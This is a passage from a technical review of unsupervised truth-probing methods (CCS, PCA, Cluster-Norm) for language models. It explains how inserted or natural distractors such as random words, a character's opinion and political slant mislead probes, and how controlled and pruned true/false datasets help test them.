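In these experiments the combination was less prominent than either feature alone, as Shah had expected. A toy model in *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) suggests why. Newgas trained a small network to compute "A and B" for every pair among a hundred on-off inputs, and found that a different weighted sum of the same neurons gives each pair's exclusive-or. In his worked example, the neurons fall into four groups, and reading a single input takes weights of at most 4 on these groups, while reading an exclusive-or takes weights of up to about 13. Training methods that penalise large weights will therefore tend to find the single feature first.

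This preference would help explain why ordinary supervised probes generalise, but it gives CCS little protection. Normalisation removes the answer word, and comparing the copies cancels whatever they share, so only combinations of the answer word with other features remain. These include both truth and the combination of the distractor with the answer word.

### A character's stated opinion

After testing "Banana" and "Shed", which are unrelated to film reviews, Farquhar and colleagues used a distractor that bears on the question. The prompt introduces Alice as an expert on the sentiment of reviews, whose answers everyone copies. A sentence after the review gives her opinion, chosen at random to be positive or negative, and the prompt ends with "I think it is" and one of the two answers.

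All the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. The CCS runs no longer split into two groups, so the result did not depend on the starting values. The results were the same at the other Chinchilla layers the researchers checked, and most results on the BoolQ and DBpedia datasets and with the T5-11B model were similar.

The instruction-tuned T5-FLAN-XXL was again harder to distract. Farquhar and colleagues varied the number of sentences stating Alice's view from zero to seven. One sentence was enough to distract Chinchilla and T5-11B, but T5-FLAN-XXL required several. They used five for their main results on T5-FLAN-XXL, and its CCS runs still varied more than those of the other two models.

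The researchers caution that the probes may only be matching two words, not representing Alice's opinion. This caveat follows from the same algebra. If d now stands for her stated view, s × d is +1 exactly when the two words match, so both explanations predict the same output on every item in the dataset. Distinguishing them would require items for which their predictions differ. For example, the prompt could express her view without either answer word ("Alice loved it"), or state that she does not find the review positive.

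Another difficulty is that the prompt says everyone copies Alice, then ends with a report of what the speaker thinks. If Alice thinks the review is positive, "I think it is positive" probably describes the speaker's view accurately, even if the review is negative. A probe that tracked the truth of that sentence would therefore also match Alice's opinion.

When Laurito and colleagues repeated this experiment on Mistral-7B, the effect was weaker. Alice's opinion reduced most CCS probes to about chance on the review's sentiment, but only a few learned her opinion instead. Mean accuracy was 56 per cent for CCS probes and 68 per cent for PCA probes. The CCS results are closest to the bottom two rows of the table of ideal outcomes. Some probes may have learned the exclusive-or of Alice's opinion and the review's sentiment, which here is equivalent to whether she is right, but only the extra column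 would show that. In the other models, her opinion often distracted the probes, though less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

### A character who is wrong about companies

In a third experiment, the prompt describes the bias of a character named Alice, but the probe's training data doesn't state her answer. The texts come from DBpedia, and each question offers the right topic and a wrong one. Every prompt starts with three examples that Alice has answered. In the control version, she gets all three right. In the altered version, she gets the one about an album right and the two about companies wrong, and the prompt explains that she is an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "company". The prompt then gives a new text and ends with Alice choosing one of the two options.

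The altered prompt describes the same bias every time, so the even split comes from the texts rather than from a random draw. Half of the texts are about companies and half are about the thirteen other topics. If Alice behaved as described, she would be right on one half and wrong on the other, giving her an overall accuracy of 50 per cent.

A probe that follows Alice perfectly therefore scores 50 per cent on all the texts together with either sign, so the pooled data can't determine the sign. If the sign is chosen using the non-company texts, as described earlier, the probe scores close to 0 on the company texts.

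In Chinchilla, almost half of the fifty CCS probes, which differed only in their starting values, gave Alice's wrong answers on company texts while doing fairly well on the other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right topic even for companies. However, in a plot of the activations, the texts formed four clusters, separated both by the right choice and by whether they were about a company. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that all the methods are sensitive to the altered prompt, even where accuracy does not show it.

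The other models did not show the effect. T5-FLAN-XXL's probes were accurate on both kinds of text with both prompts. The researchers suspected that repeating Alice's bias might change this, but left that to future work. With both prompts, T5-11B's CCS probes scored about 60 per cent on the other topics and much higher on companies, probably because they had mainly learned to recognise companies.

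Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result on three smaller models. Most of their CCS probes were accurate on company texts and none had an accuracy near 0, while the PCA probe for Mistral-7B got all the company texts right. The researchers suggest that a 7-billion-parameter model represents Alice's bias less clearly than Chinchilla does. Yet the bias greatly reduced the models' own accuracy on company questions, from 96 to 39 per cent for Mistral-7B and from 97 to 17 per cent for Llama-3-8B. Most of the probes still found the right topic despite this effect. This counts in favour of unsupervised probing, which is meant to recover right answers from a model's activations when its outputs are wrong.

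The Chinchilla result also has more than one possible interpretation. The completed prompt says that Alice chose a particular option. If she avoids saying "company", a sentence in which she gives the wrong topic accurately describes her behaviour. The probes that matched Alice's answers rather than the topic of the text may therefore have been tracking the truth of the completed sentence. A fairer test would keep the description of Alice but end the prompt with a plain claim about the text.

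### Artificial distractors and the value of a pass

Farquhar and colleagues concede that no real dataset is likely to have "Banana" or "Shed" at the end of every prompt. The distractor has exactly two values in equal numbers, does not vary in wording, and appears right where the probe reads. Naturally occurring features are messier and may be much less salient. We therefore can't estimate from these experiments how often a label-free probe would go wrong on ordinary data.

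Experiments with random distractors do refute the more general claim that the CCS objective steers a probe towards truth. An artificial example is enough for that, and a clean one makes the failure easy to identify. Features that nobody inserted can have a similar effect, as the pleasant and unpleasant options in COPA showed. A researcher could also easily overlook a pattern such as half the questions starting with "What" and the other half with "Why". More natural insertions, such as the sycophancy, punctuation and tense features that Canavan and colleagues tried, give a better idea of the practical risk.

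A probe passes the test if its truth accuracy stays the same as in the control run and its distractor accuracy stays near 50 per cent. Passing shows that the probe is robust to that distractor, in that model and with that wording, but not that it tracks truth. A probe that tracked the beliefs of well-informed people would also pass. So would a probe that relied on another surface feature that agrees with truth on 80 per cent of the items, since it would score 80 per cent on truth, as in the control run, and 50 per cent on the distractor.

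A pass can also depend on the strength of the distractor. T5-FLAN-XXL would have passed with one sentence of Alice's opinion and failed with five. On DBpedia, Chinchilla's PCA probe passed, but the second principal component tracked the inserted word, so a somewhat more salient word might have reversed the outcome. It is more informative to repeat the test with increasingly strong distractors and report the strength at which the probe switches to the distractor.

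## Realistic competing features and attempts to suppress them

Canavan and colleagues tested label-free probes against features more likely to occur in practice than a random final word, such as an authority's opinion or the political slant of a statement. They also tested several ways to make probes more robust. Most of their experiments used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that had not been further trained as a chatbot.

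### A professor's answer, punctuation and tense

The first experiments use GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Each problem has two solutions written by language models, one correct and one incorrect. The prompt shows both, followed by the claim that Response 1 is more correct than Response 2. The contrast pair consists of two copies of this prompt, one ending in "True" and the other in "False".

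The researchers then gave one of the two solutions, chosen at random, an extra feature. To test sycophancy, they added a line in which the speaker is unsure but reports that a professor gave the answer found in that solution. To test punctuation, they added exclamation marks, question marks and full stops to the solution, and to test tense, they rewrote it in the past or future. They tested each feature separately, using these methods:

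| Method | How it scores a claim |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | Compares the model's probabilities for "True" and "False" as the next word |
| Few-shot prompt with random labels | Does the same after a series of examples with random answers |
| Bootstrapped few-shot prompt | Does the same after examples with the model's own earlier answers, over several rounds |
| CCS and PCA probes | Use a direction found from unlabelled target questions |
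| Random probe | Uses a direction drawn at random |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Uses a direction learned from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger |
| CCS with easy labels | Minimises the CCS loss on the target questions plus a supervised loss on the easy statements |
| Ensembles | Add up weighted scores from many random probes or principal components |

A supervised probe and a few-shot prompt with correct answers served as ceilings. For all the probes, the researchers used the layer at which CCS did best on the unmodified maths problems. This choice requires labels and may slightly exaggerate how much accuracy CCS loses when they add a feature.

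The professor's answer reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the punctuation was altered, and within 2 points when the tense was altered.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's answer had the largest effect because it is the most salient of the three features. This is plausible, but they infer salience from the same accuracy losses that salience is meant to explain. An independent check could train a supervised probe for each feature and measure how much the contrast-pair differences vary along that probe's direction. If salience is the cause, features with more variance should produce larger losses.

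The average loss can also understate the effect. Suppose a probe is 80 per cent accurate without the professor's answer. With it, the probe might be 90 per cent accurate on problems where he is right and 50 per cent accurate where he is wrong. If the two groups are the same size, overall accuracy would fall by only 10 points, to 70 per cent, although accuracy differs by 40 points between them. Reporting the groups separately would show this difference.

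A professor's answer is also normally good evidence. The researchers assigned it at random, but nothing in the prompt indicates this, and the model has to judge the solutions without writing out any working. If the model represents the professor's answer as more likely to be correct, even a probe that perfectly recovered the model's estimate of the truth would lose accuracy. Punctuation and tense provide no such evidence, which could be another reason they did less harm. One could test this by attributing the answer to someone who guesses at random. If the model discounts the guess, only a probe that detects a match with the stated answer should still follow it.

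### Two real features in the same text

Canavan and colleagues also used texts with naturally occurring competing features. The LIAR dataset contains statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, labelled for factual correctness and political leaning. The two labels are uncorrelated, so a method cannot do well on one by tracking the other.

The researchers wrote two prompts for these statements. One contains the claim that the statement is politically left-wing, and the other contains the claim that it is factually correct. A truth probe should match different labels in the two cases, because the claim it has to judge is different. If political leaning is the more salient feature, a probe that simply follows salience should match the political labels both times:

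| What the probe follows | Claim about political leaning | Claim about factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of the claim | Matches political labels | Matches factual labels |
| Political leaning | Matches political labels | Matches political labels |

Either kind of probe would do well with the political prompt, so a researcher needs the factual prompt to avoid mistaking a detector of political leaning for a truth probe.

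With the political prompt, every method matched the political labels better than the factual ones, as it should. With the factual prompt, every method except the ensembles of principal components still matched the political labels better. An 8-billion-parameter model may not encode whether many of these statements are correct, but that alone would leave a method near 50 per cent on both sets of labels and would not explain a clearly better match to the political ones.

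The unsupervised training objective can't be the only cause either. The zero-shot prompt also favoured the political labels, though it involves no probe and no training. The easy-to-hard probe did too, though its training statements compare numbers and have no political slant. Perhaps Llama 3.1 8B's estimate of whether a political statement is correct depends partly on the statement's slant. A probe that recovered that estimate would then favour the political labels too, and a better training method would not fix the problem.

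A similar test used Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites. The researchers paired toxicity with sexual explicitness and varied which of the two the claim was about. When the claim was that a comment was sexually explicit, every label-free or easy-to-hard method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. Sexually explicit comments may often be toxic too, so a method that tracked explicitness would probably match some of the toxicity labels, but it should match the explicitness labels better.

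The two exceptions came from different methods. Ensembles of principal components resisted the competing feature on LIAR but not on Civil Comments, and bootstrapped prompting did the reverse. A developer who tested either method on only one of these datasets could easily conclude that the method had solved the problem.

### Unequal numbers of true and false claims

Most studies train label-free probes on datasets with roughly equal numbers of true and false claims. Someone searching for rare errors would not have a balanced dataset and could not reliably build one without labels. This imbalance should affect CCS because normalisation gives the "Yes" copies and the "No" copies the same mean. That makes it hard for a probe to learn that the answer to most questions is "no", as Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues explain in *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation*,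 a post about the same experiments.

The idealised sum from the first section shows how large the effect should be. Let q be the share of training questions whose answer is yes. The mean of the "Yes" copies then contains (2q − 1)t, and the mean of the "No" copies contains the opposite. After normalisation, the difference between the two copies of a question is

4(1 − q)t if the answer is yes, and −4qt if it is no.

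The variance of these differences along the truth direction is 16q(1 − q) times the squared length of t. It is largest when q is 0.5, and falls to 36 per cent of that maximum when q is 0.9 and 4 per cent when q is 0.99. An unbalanced training set therefore makes truth less salient, while a competing feature that varies independently of the answers keeps its full variance.

The formula gives the same result for q and 1 − q, so training only on correct solutions should do as much harm as training only on incorrect ones. In the maths experiment described earlier, only the correct solutions caused the expected harm, possibly because incorrect solutions vary more. Some contain a small slip and others are absurd, so they could still be spread out along the truth direction after normalisation, whereas the formula assumes that every incorrect solution is equally far from the truth. This explanation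 would need its own test, such as training on incorrect solutions that all contain the same kind of error.

As a possible remedy, Canavan and colleagues mention using a weak classifier, such as a zero-shot prompt, to assign rough labels and then resampling the training set to balance them. They warn that this classifier could be vulnerable to the other problems they studied. If it sorted claims by a salient distractor, the researcher would balance the distractor instead of truth.

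### Claims without a right answer

A probe always outputs a score, even for a claim that is neither true nor false. To see what probes do with such claims, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgments, such as the claim that the law should treat the right to bear arms as a fundamental liberty. They used another language model, GPT-4o mini, to phrase each judgment as the answer to a question and exclude claims that facts could settle. They ran this test on the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

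Ideally, correct maths solutions would get high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and value judgments scores in between. The researchers measured this with relative confidence, the share of the total variance in the scores that comes from variation among the maths scores:

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μG − μP)²]

Here G stands for the maths scores, P for the political scores, and μG and μP for their means. Relative confidence is 1 if the maths scores vary and every political claim gets the average maths score, 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and close to 0 if the probe mostly separates maths from politics. For example, if both sets have a variance of 0.25 but their means are 3 and −3, relative confidence is 0.125/9.25, or about 0.01.

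Every label-free and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60 per cent, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths solutions. If the maths and political scores have the same mean, 60 per cent corresponds to 1.5 times as much variance in the maths scores, so even at that limit a method's confidence would be far from confined to maths.

The methods failed in different ways. CCS separated the claims by the dataset they came from. This resembles the "Banana" experiment, because the topic and the answer word together can distinguish the two copies of each pair. Bootstrapped prompting ranked the maths solutions well but was overconfident about politics and classified all the liberal answers as correct. A supervised probe did well when the researchers trained it to output 0.5 for value judgments, so the activations contain enough information to treat the two kinds of claim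 differently.

If value judgments can be true or false, or if the model represents them that way, a truth probe that scores them confidently is not necessarily making an error. The mixture is also artificial, as Canavan and colleagues acknowledge, and the sharp contrast between maths and politics made it easy to sort claims by origin. In practice, though, the result means that a user can't treat a confident score as a sign that the model knows the answer, or even that there is one.

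### Cluster normalisation

Ordinary normalisation removes the answer word but leaves the combination of the answer word with a distractor. Laurito and colleagues proposed removing this combination as well, by normalising groups of similar questions separately. Their method, cluster normalisation or Cluster-Norm, works as follows:

1. Run both copies of every contrast pair through the model and record their activations.
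2. Average the two activations in each pair.
3. Use a clustering algorithm to group the pairs by these averages. Laurito and colleagues used HDBSCAN, which does not need to know the number of groups in advance, and set a minimum group size of five.
4. Within each group, subtract the mean of the "positive" copies from each "positive" copy and divide by their standard deviation. Do the same for the "negative" copies.
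5. Train a CCS or PCA probe on the normalised activations.

In the extended sum from the "Banana" experiment, every term that depends on the answer word has opposite signs in the two copies, so averaging the copies cancels these terms. This leaves c + d·b, with c for the review's content and d·b for the inserted word. The pairs can therefore form a "Banana" group and a "Shed" group.

Within the "Banana" group, the combination of answer word and inserted word, m, has the same sign in every "positive" copy. Subtracting the group's mean removes it, just as ordinary normalisation removes the answer word. Leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, the difference between the two copies is then

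2(r·t + r·d·k)

where t is the truth direction and k is the direction for the combination of truth and the inserted word. In the earlier numerical example, the variances along t, m and k were 16, 36 and 4, so the PCA probe followed m. With m gone, it follows t.

Laurito and colleagues tested the method on film reviews with two of the distractors Farquhar and colleagues had used, random words and Alice's opinion. The mean accuracies for Mistral-7B were:

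| Distractor | Probe | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster-Norm | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

Cluster-Norm greatly improved three of the four results but hardly changed the PCA probe's accuracy with Alice's opinion. Averaged over six models, it helped with both distractors, though less with Alice's opinion than with random words. Phi-2's probes, however, did worse with Cluster-Norm in the Alice experiment. Laurito and colleagues suggest that this model may be less capable than the others.

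"Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge" applies Cluster-Norm only to the training data. It uses ordinary normalisation for the test data, because a probe meant for new datasets will encounter questions that belong to none of the original groups. This makes the test more realistic but also harder, because the distractor is still present in the test activations and the probe must have learned a direction that is largely unaffected by it.

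### How clustering could remove truth

Laurito and colleagues note that their method assumes the average of a contrast pair contains no information about truth. In the extended sum, the truth of a completed prompt cancels in the average, but the content of the review remains, including whether the review is positive. If the method grouped reviews by sentiment, every "positive" copy in the group of positive reviews would be true, so subtracting the group's mean would remove truth along with the answer word.

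Small groups can be unbalanced by chance, which brings back the problem of unbalanced training sets within each group. If each review in a group of five is independently positive or negative with equal probability, all five match one time in sixteen, and normalisation then removes truth from the group completely. Across all such groups of five, the variance along the truth direction is on average 80 per cent of what an exactly even split would give.

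The losses seem to have been small on the datasets Laurito and colleagues used. On CommonClaim, a set of true and false claims that includes common misconceptions, Cluster-Norm changed CCS accuracy by at most one percentage point and left PCA accuracy unchanged across three prompts without an inserted distractor. The groups evidently did not match the right answers closely enough to do much harm, but someone without known answers could not confirm this for their own data.

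### Retesting the repair on another distractor

Canavan and colleagues applied Cluster-Norm to the maths problems with a professor's answer. Cluster-Norm did not make CCS or PCA probes appreciably more accurate than ordinary normalisation did.

A possible reason is that the professor's answer does not divide the prompts into two obvious groups. "Banana" and "Shed" are fixed words, whereas the professor gives a different number for each problem. The distractor is whether this number matches the first or second solution, and pairs that share this relation may otherwise have little in common. The clustering algorithm could easily group them by topic or length instead, in which case each group's mean would contain little of the distractor and subtracting that mean would change little.

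One could check this by testing whether the groups predict which solution the professor supports and whether they predict which solution is correct. Cluster-Norm cannot remove the professor's influence if the groups don't predict which one he supports, and it may remove information about truth if they predict which one is correct. These tests need labels only to diagnose the method on a test set, so the probe itself would still be trained without labels.

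The retest covers one model and one distractor, so it does not show that Cluster-Norm fails on realistic features in general. The task, model and distractor all differ from those in the original experiments, and any of these changes could explain the different result. But the film-review experiments were unusually favourable to clustering, since their distractors had exactly two values and affected every prompt. Their gains are not evidence that the method works on distractors that form less distinct groups.

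### Ensembles and easy labelled data

Another approach is to look for truth among many candidates, since the most salient feature may be the wrong one. Canavan and colleagues built ensembles from 128 or 256 random probes or principal components and combined their scores in two ways.

Consensus weighting uses no labels. It adds the candidates one at a time and reverses any that disagrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the training questions. The weights are always 1 or −1, so the procedure cannot discard a candidate that tracks a distractor. If many candidates partly track the same distractor, reversing them to agree could reinforce it.

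Easy-to-hard weighting weights each candidate by its AUROC on the easy, labelled number comparisons, in proportion to e^(10 × (AUROC − 0.5)). A candidate with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at chance, but if the other 127 candidates are all at chance, it still gets only about 30 per cent of the total weight. Candidates whose scores vary more also have more influence on the weighted sum. The researchers tried scaling all the candidates to the same variance, but this reduced accuracy when the prompts included the professor's answer.

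Principal-component ensembles succeeded on LIAR but not on Civil Comments. On the mixture of maths and politics, the version with easy-to-hard weights ranked the maths solutions poorly.

Adding the easy labels to the CCS objective did not solve the problem either. CCS was meant to find features that matter in the target questions, and the labels were meant to rule out those unrelated to truth. But the labels can only rule out features that vary in the easy statements. The number comparisons don't include a professor's opinion, so a probe can follow the professor's opinion on the maths problems without making any errors on the comparisons. The supervised part of the loss would not penalise such a probe, and the CCS part could reward it.

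Inserting a professor's opinion at random into the easy statements would make the labels useful against that distractor, but the researcher must know about the distractor beforehand. Any repair designed around a known distractor has this limitation, so success on that distractor does not show that the repair works on others. A better test is to fix all the settings using some distractors and then try the unchanged method on different kinds, including naturally occurring ones. The test should also include data without an added distractor, and training sets with unequal numbers of true and false claims, to check that the repair has not also removed truth.

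## True/false datasets with controlled wording

A researcher can change the data used to test a probe instead of changing how the probe learns. If the true and false statements in a test set have the same words, length and number of negations, a probe that uses only these features will score 50 per cent, so a probe that scores higher must be using something else.

### True and false statements from the same words

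In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) generated most of their datasets from fixed templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". For this template, they used cities with more than 500,000 people, left out city-states and cities that share a name, and wrote one true and one false statement about each city. The labels are therefore balanced, and the two statements about a city differ only in the country.

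The country named in a statement can still predict whether the statement is true. Suppose 40 per cent of the cities are in China and the rest are spread evenly over twelve other countries. If every wrong country were equally likely, "China" would end 40 per cent of the true statements but only 5 per cent of the false ones. Marks and Tegmark instead chose false countries in proportion to their frequency in the true statements. In this example, that raises China's share of the false statements from 5 per cent to about 25. The share can't reach 40 per cent because a false statement about a Chinese city can't end in "China".

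Swapping the countries of two cities means that no single name reveals whether a statement is true. "Paris is in France", "Hanoi is in Vietnam", "Paris is in Vietnam" and "Hanoi is in France" use each name once in a true statement and once in a false one.

A second dataset contains English translations of Spanish words. Half the words have the right translation, and half have a wrong one from the same list. Marks, who speaks Spanish, deleted ambiguous words by hand.

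Two more datasets compare numbers, with the templates "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". They use the 45 number words from fifty-one to ninety-nine that are not multiples of ten, which gives 45 × 44 = 1,980 statements per template. Each word occurs equally often in true and false statements, but its position is still a clue, since a statement that begins "Ninety-nine is larger than" is always true. A rule that checks only whether the first number is in the upper half of the range gets about 76 per cent of the "larger" statements right, but only about 24 per cent of the "smaller" ones. Testing a probe on both datasets with one fixed sign therefore shows whether it relies on this rule.

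Marks and Tegmark saw this kind of pattern in the 13-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA-2. True and false statements separated in opposite directions in the two datasets, as they would along a feature like the size of the first number. In the 70-billion-parameter version, they separated in the same direction in both datasets.

If each clause of a compound "and" statement were true with probability 0.5, only a quarter of the statements would be true. Marks and Tegmark made each clause true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, so that half of the statements are true. A probe that tracked only the truth of the second clause would still get about 79 per cent right, since it would err only when the second clause is true and the first is false.

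When a claim's truth depends on a passage, researchers can change the passage and keep the claim's wording the same. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, did this with FEVER, a dataset of claims paired with evidence that may support or refute them. For a sample of pairs, they wrote a second claim and second evidence that contradicted the originals, such as a claim and evidence that Tim Roth is American to match "Tim Roth is an English actor" and its evidence. Crossing the claims with the evidence gives four pairs, in which each claim is supported once and refuted once. A classifier that ignores the evidence will score 50 per cent on them. Three classifiers trained on the original data scored 81 to 86 per cent on ordinary FEVER pairs and 56 to 59 per cent on the new ones. Researchers could test a truth probe the same way by including the evidence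 in the prompt.

### Crossing truth with text probability

Text probability, meaning how likely a language model finds a piece of text, is harder to control than length, because true sentences are often also the more probable ones. The researcher needs true statements that are improbable and false statements that are probable. Negation supplies both:

| | Probable text | Improbable text |
|---|---|---|
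| True | The city of Paris is in France. | The city of Paris is not in Vietnam. |
| False | The city of Paris is not in France. | The city of Paris is in Vietnam. |

"Not in France" counts as probable because, after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B rates "France" the most probable country.

Suppose a test set has 100 statements of each of the four kinds. The table below gives the percentage of each kind that four imaginary probes rate true:

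| What the probe follows | True, probable | True, improbable | False, probable | False, improbable | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Text probability | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| Absence of "not" | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50% |
| Truth and probability | 95 | 60 | 40 | 5 | 77.5% |

On average, the last probe rates 77.5 per cent of true statements and 22.5 per cent of false ones as true, a difference of 55 percentage points. For probable and improbable statements, the averages are 67.5 and 32.5 per cent, a difference of 35 points. The probe's accuracy is only 60 per cent on statements that are true but improbable or false but probable.

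As with any distractor that correlates with truth, the overall score depends on how often the two agree in the test set. This probe would score 88 per cent if truth and probability agreed on 80 per cent of the statements, but 67 per cent if they agreed on only 20 per cent.

These statements can't distinguish a probe that follows text probability from one that ignores "not" and detects only whether Paris and France belong together. To tell the two apart, the researcher would need improbable truths, such as surprising facts, and probable falsehoods, such as popular misconceptions, all worded without negation.

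### A control set without truth

Marks and Tegmark made negated versions of the city and translation statements and measured how truth correlated with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to each statement:

| Dataset | Correlation between truth and text probability |
|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 |
| Translations | 0.95 |
| Negated cities | −0.63 |
| Negated translations | −0.89 |

A probe that follows text probability should therefore do well on the affirmative statements and worse than chance on the negated ones.

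To see how such a probe behaves, they also built a control set of texts that vary in probability but make no factual claims. They used LLaMA-13B, an earlier model, to generate 10,000 texts of up to 100 tokens, each ending in either the model's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely. They then trained supervised probes to tell these two kinds of text apart and tested the probes on the true/false datasets.

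The likelihood probes were accurate on some datasets, such as the translations, but did worse than chance on others, especially those where probability and truth are anti-correlated. The below-chance scores suggest that the probes were still tracking probability, which led them to the wrong answer. If they had failed only because short factual sentences were unfamiliar, their scores would probably have been near 50 per cent.

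This shows that a likelihood probe is a poor truth probe, but a probe trained on true and false statements may still use likelihood. A probe trained only on the affirmative city statements could have learned either truth or likelihood. Training on the city statements and their negations together improved average accuracy on other datasets, mostly because the probes did better on negated translations. A probe that relied mainly on likelihood would not show this improvement.

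For CCS, Marks and Tegmark paired each city statement with its negation, and each "larger" statement with the matching "smaller" one. In the 13B and 70B models, the CCS probes were about as accurate as supervised probes on other datasets. The CCS probes trained on number comparisons classified more than 95 per cent of the affirmative translations correctly, as the supervised probes did.

That figure doesn't settle whether the probe tracks truth, because truth and text probability correlate at 0.95 on the affirmative translations. Accuracy on the negated translations is the stricter test. Results on the city pairs are also ambiguous. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" are both probable text, so a probe can't separate them by probability alone. But it can separate them by combining probability with the presence of "not", and in these statements that combination coincides with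 truth.

In an intervention experiment, researchers added a direction to LLaMA-2-70B's activations on false translations. The direction CCS found using the city pairs moved the model's answers 55 per cent of the way towards those it gave for true translations. A supervised direction, which runs from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones, moved them 81 per cent of the way.

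### What six surface features reveal

Most existing benchmarks were not built with such controls. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, measured how well surface features predict the labels in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with a misconception. In the version they audited, each of 790 questions has one correct and one incorrect answer. They computed six features from each answer, without looking at the question:

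- whether it starts with a negation
- how many negation words it contains
- the rate of hedging words such as "probably"
- the number of words
- the average length of the words
- the share of words that are distinct

They trained a logistic regression on these features and tested it by cross-validation, keeping both answers to each question in the same fold. It separated correct from incorrect answers with an accuracy of 68.9 per cent and an AUROC of 0.715. Negation contributed most. "No" occurs in 195 correct answers and 49 incorrect ones, and "nothing" occurs in 61 correct answers and none of the incorrect ones. Without the two negation features, the AUROC fell to 0.592.

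The same six features gave an AUROC of 0.973 on HaluEval QA, a dataset of accurate and fabricated answers. The fabricated answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) had already documented this length difference. The features also gave 0.821 on MedHallu, a medical dataset, but only 0.525 on BoolQ, which Farquhar and colleagues used in their distractor experiments.

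A score of this kind shows what a probe could use, but the probe may not use it. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) makes this point about classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Simple models can often guess the label from one of the two sentences, but classifiers that saw both were often right where that guess was wrong. Likewise, a probe with an AUROC of 0.8 on TruthfulQA may rely little on negation, and measuring its accuracy on the answers that the six features misclassify would help to test this.

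### Pruning the pairs that leak most

Namjoo and colleagues also developed Audit-Prune, an algorithm that removes question-answer pairs until the six features barely predict the label. For each pair i and feature f, let Δᵢf be the feature's value in the correct answer minus its value in the incorrect answer, divided by the feature's standard deviation. Let βf be the weight the logistic regression gives to the feature. The pair's score is

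bᵢ = Σ |βf| × |Δᵢf|

where the sum includes only features whose difference in this pair has the same sign as the average difference in the dataset. A high score means that the pair strongly reinforces the clues the classifier uses.

Suppose correct answers contain more negations and more words on average, and the weights are 0.8 for negations and 0.1 for words. If the correct answer in a pair is 1.5 standard deviations higher in negations and 0.5 higher in words, the pair's score is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.25. If the correct answer is instead 1.5 standard deviations lower in negations, only the word count contributes, and the score is 0.05. The algorithm would remove the first pair long before the second.

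It works as follows:

1. Fit the six-feature classifier to the remaining pairs and score each pair.
2. Remove the pair with the highest score.
3. Repeat until the cross-validated AUROC is no higher than a chosen threshold.
4. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that keep the AUROC within the threshold, until a full pass restores none.

With a threshold of 0.53, the algorithm kept 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 that it had removed and then restored. The six features then had an AUROC of 0.528 and an accuracy of 52.2 per cent. Random subsets of 476 pairs had an average AUROC of 0.715, so the smaller dataset did not cause the drop in AUROC. Recomputing the scores after each removal mattered because removing pairs in a fixed order by initial score never brought the AUROC below 0.58.

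The 0.528 is not an independent estimate of the remaining leakage, because the algorithm used the same measure to decide which pairs to keep. Pruning also changed the mix of topics. It kept 78 of 100 pairs about general misconceptions but only 6 of 22 about superstitions, probably because the right answer to a question about a superstition is often that nothing happens. A change in a probe's accuracy after pruning could therefore partly reflect the new mix of topics.

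### Answers with the clues reversed

If a classifier has learned to associate negation and hedging with correct answers, it should do badly when the incorrect answers have these features. Namjoo and colleagues tested this with 131 new questions about misconceptions. For each one, a language model wrote a plain correct answer of 7 to 10 words and an incorrect answer of 13 to 18 words that began with a negation and contained a hedge. A second model and then the researchers checked the answers.

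The classifiers were supervised. Each was a logistic regression trained on labelled TruthfulQA answers, using vectors from one of nine language or text-embedding models. The researchers trained every classifier on the full dataset, on random subsets of 476 pairs, and on the 476 pairs that remained after pruning. Chance is 50 per cent. Five of the nine classifiers fell below it after training on the full dataset:

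| Model supplying the vectors | Full dataset | Random 476 pairs | Pruned 476 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 24.2% | 45.0% |
| BGE-large | 34.4% | 34.7% | 45.8% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 40.4% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 33.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47.3% | 51.3% | 51.9% |

The other four scored between 59 and 63 per cent after training on the full dataset. Pruning improved eight of the nine classifiers, and the improvement was statistically significant for five.

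The incorrect answers are often convoluted. For example, one in the instructions to the model said that knuckle cracking "does not typically pass without consequence to your joints". A classifier could score badly because the underlying model handles double negatives poorly, which may be why two classifiers stayed below chance even after pruning. But the test questions were the same for every training set, so their difficulty can't explain why pruning helped.

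The researchers also had a language model write 131 factual questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer in no prescribed style. Pruning the training data made no significant difference to how any of the nine classifiers scored on these questions, and after training on the full dataset the classifiers scored only 53 to 68 per cent. Even these answers had surface clues, since the six-feature classifier scored 59.5 per cent on them after training on the full dataset and 67.9 per cent after training on the pruned one.

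### Auditing data for an unsupervised probe

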